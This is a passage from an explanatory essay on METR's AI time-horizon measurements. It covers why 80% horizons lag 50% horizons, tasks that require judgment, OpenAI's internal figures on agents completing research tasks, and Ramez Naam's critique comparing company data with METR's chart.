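The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes, to about half an hour. Someone who needed at least four out of five results to be right could therefore give Opus 4.5 only slightly longer tasks than GPT-5.

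A mix of easy and hard tasks, which made average success fall more slowly in the earlier example, also lowers this ratio. Suppose that the agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on the 40% of tasks that are hard and a much longer one on the other 60%. The average success rate at length t, in minutes, is then

0.4 × 2^(−t/15) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/b),

where b is the half-life on easy tasks.

| Half-life on hard tasks | Half-life on easy tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
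|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 15 min (no difference) | 5 min | 15 min | 0.32 |
| 15 min | 4 hours | 13 min | 73 min | 0.18 |
| 15 min | 10 hours | 14 min | 158 min | 0.09 |

An agent reaches its 80% horizon at the task length where it starts to fail many of the hard tasks, so getting better at easy ones hardly changes that horizon. At the 50% horizon, it already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so this horizon depends on how long the easy tasks can get before the agent fails them too. A model that improves only on easy tasks therefore has a much longer 50% horizon and almost the same 80% horizon.

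The measured ratios are evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but Zhao's proof implies that they don't show how the rate changes within a task. The value for Opus 4.5 is also imprecise. According to The Decoder, METR thought the upper limit of more than 20 hours on the model's 50% horizon was probably noise from limited data.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's enlarged task set. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the 80% horizon was at most a quarter as long. The 80% horizon had grown a great deal by then, but it was still shorter than it would be under a single constant failure rate.

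### Tasks that require judgment

Most of METR's original tasks had a clear goal and an automatic check. Witkin argues that this makes them a poor model of real work, and quotes METR's own list of differences: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they rarely limit resources, and few punish mistakes. The lack of punishment matters especially for long tasks, because an agent that can retry safely has much less need to plan ahead than one whose first error is permanent.

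Rein told AXRP that METR chose tasks in software, cybersecurity and AI research because these fields matter most for the risks it studies and developers concentrate on them. A program can also check the answers. He accepted that results on these tasks may overstate what models can do elsewhere, but thought developers might be able to extend the same training methods to other work.

Those methods seem likely to fall short on judgment. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a program can provide for code by running tests, but not for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Such choices correspond to strategy rather than tactics in games, but research has no rules that determine a winner.

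The November update includes several tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR was already using a set of rated arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

Newer models improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Most likely, a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use, but the press accounts do not explain how the ratings relate to that finding.

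The results are too few to establish a trend. Faisal reports that the update contains only a small number of such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to measure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The results do show that a model can have a horizon of about a week on checkable work and still fail to produce a research plan that experts want.

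METR has also tested models on open-ended research with a numerical result. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, so most easy improvements were gone.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and with larger budgets people achieved more than the models for the same money. The people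 METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An automatic check can reject those ideas, but the researcher still has to decide which idea to try next.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Another way to deal with unrealistic tasks is to measure the work people give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own. The first two columns of the table give its figures. The other two are rough calculations from those figures, using the same kind of curve as METR and placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean (2.8 or 5.7 hours) of its lower and upper time limits.

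| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 min | about 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2 h 15 min | about 16 min |

The implied 80% horizons are the least reliable figures here, because they are extrapolated from a curve fitted to much longer tasks. With that caveat, the pattern resembles METR's results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, and the 80% horizon hardly changed.

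A mix of easy and hard work is a plausible cause. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one and 25% that required code for running and serving models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, a report by the Russian site ixbt.com, also gives the company's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. These kinds of work may differ in length as well as difficulty, so the success rates alone don't establish the cause.

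*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if researchers moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the tasks that agents usually fail.

### Are the company figures comparable with METR's?

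Ramez Naam, an author and investor, concludes from data of this kind that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, so it matches the rough calculation above partly by coincidence.

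Naam finds that predictions based on METR's chart are 33 times higher than these values for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. The predictions are calculated from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by assuming that every five points double the 80% horizon. They are not measurements of the same models on METR's tasks. Against the 4 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview, the gap would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, but that comparison is also imperfect because the models differ.

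Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled person who is new to the problem. Naam cites an estimate that someone who has worked on the same code for a year may be up to ten times as fast. A bug that takes such a person 16 minutes could then be a task of 2 hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. If the company data use experts' times and the full factor of ten applies, Naam's gaps shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam is right that the factor is too small to explain the whole discrepancy, but it could explain most of it.

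The standards of success also differ. On METR's original tasks, a program checks the result against a fixed goal. A company researcher may give an agent a vague request, leave out a fact that everyone on the team knows, or reject code that works but would be hard to maintain. Naam's correction covers some of these problems but can't make the two standards equivalent. These problems are also part of what makes real work difficult, so removing all of them would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

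Naam's choice of an 80% success rate sharpens the contrast. OpenAI's October figures put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, and benchmarks don't explain the difference between that and 16 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time may save a lot of work if a person can check the result quickly, but even 80% is too low when a hidden mistake would spoil weeks of later research.

Naam's argument that the gap is widening deserves more weight, because a constant difference in how METR and the companies count time would not make it grow. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. A shift towards harder requests could explain some of that, as could progress mostly on the kinds of work agents already did well. OpenAI's figures cannot separate these two explanations. OpenAI agrees with Naam on the direction of the difference.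 Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

AI can greatly speed up research even if agents can complete only short tasks on their own. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic from November 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that the benefit came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from agents completing research on their own.

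OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day, according to ixbt.com. The researchers said people had still come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and thought they were better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue. One researcher, who works on the early stage of training, was not at all sure that this advantage would last.
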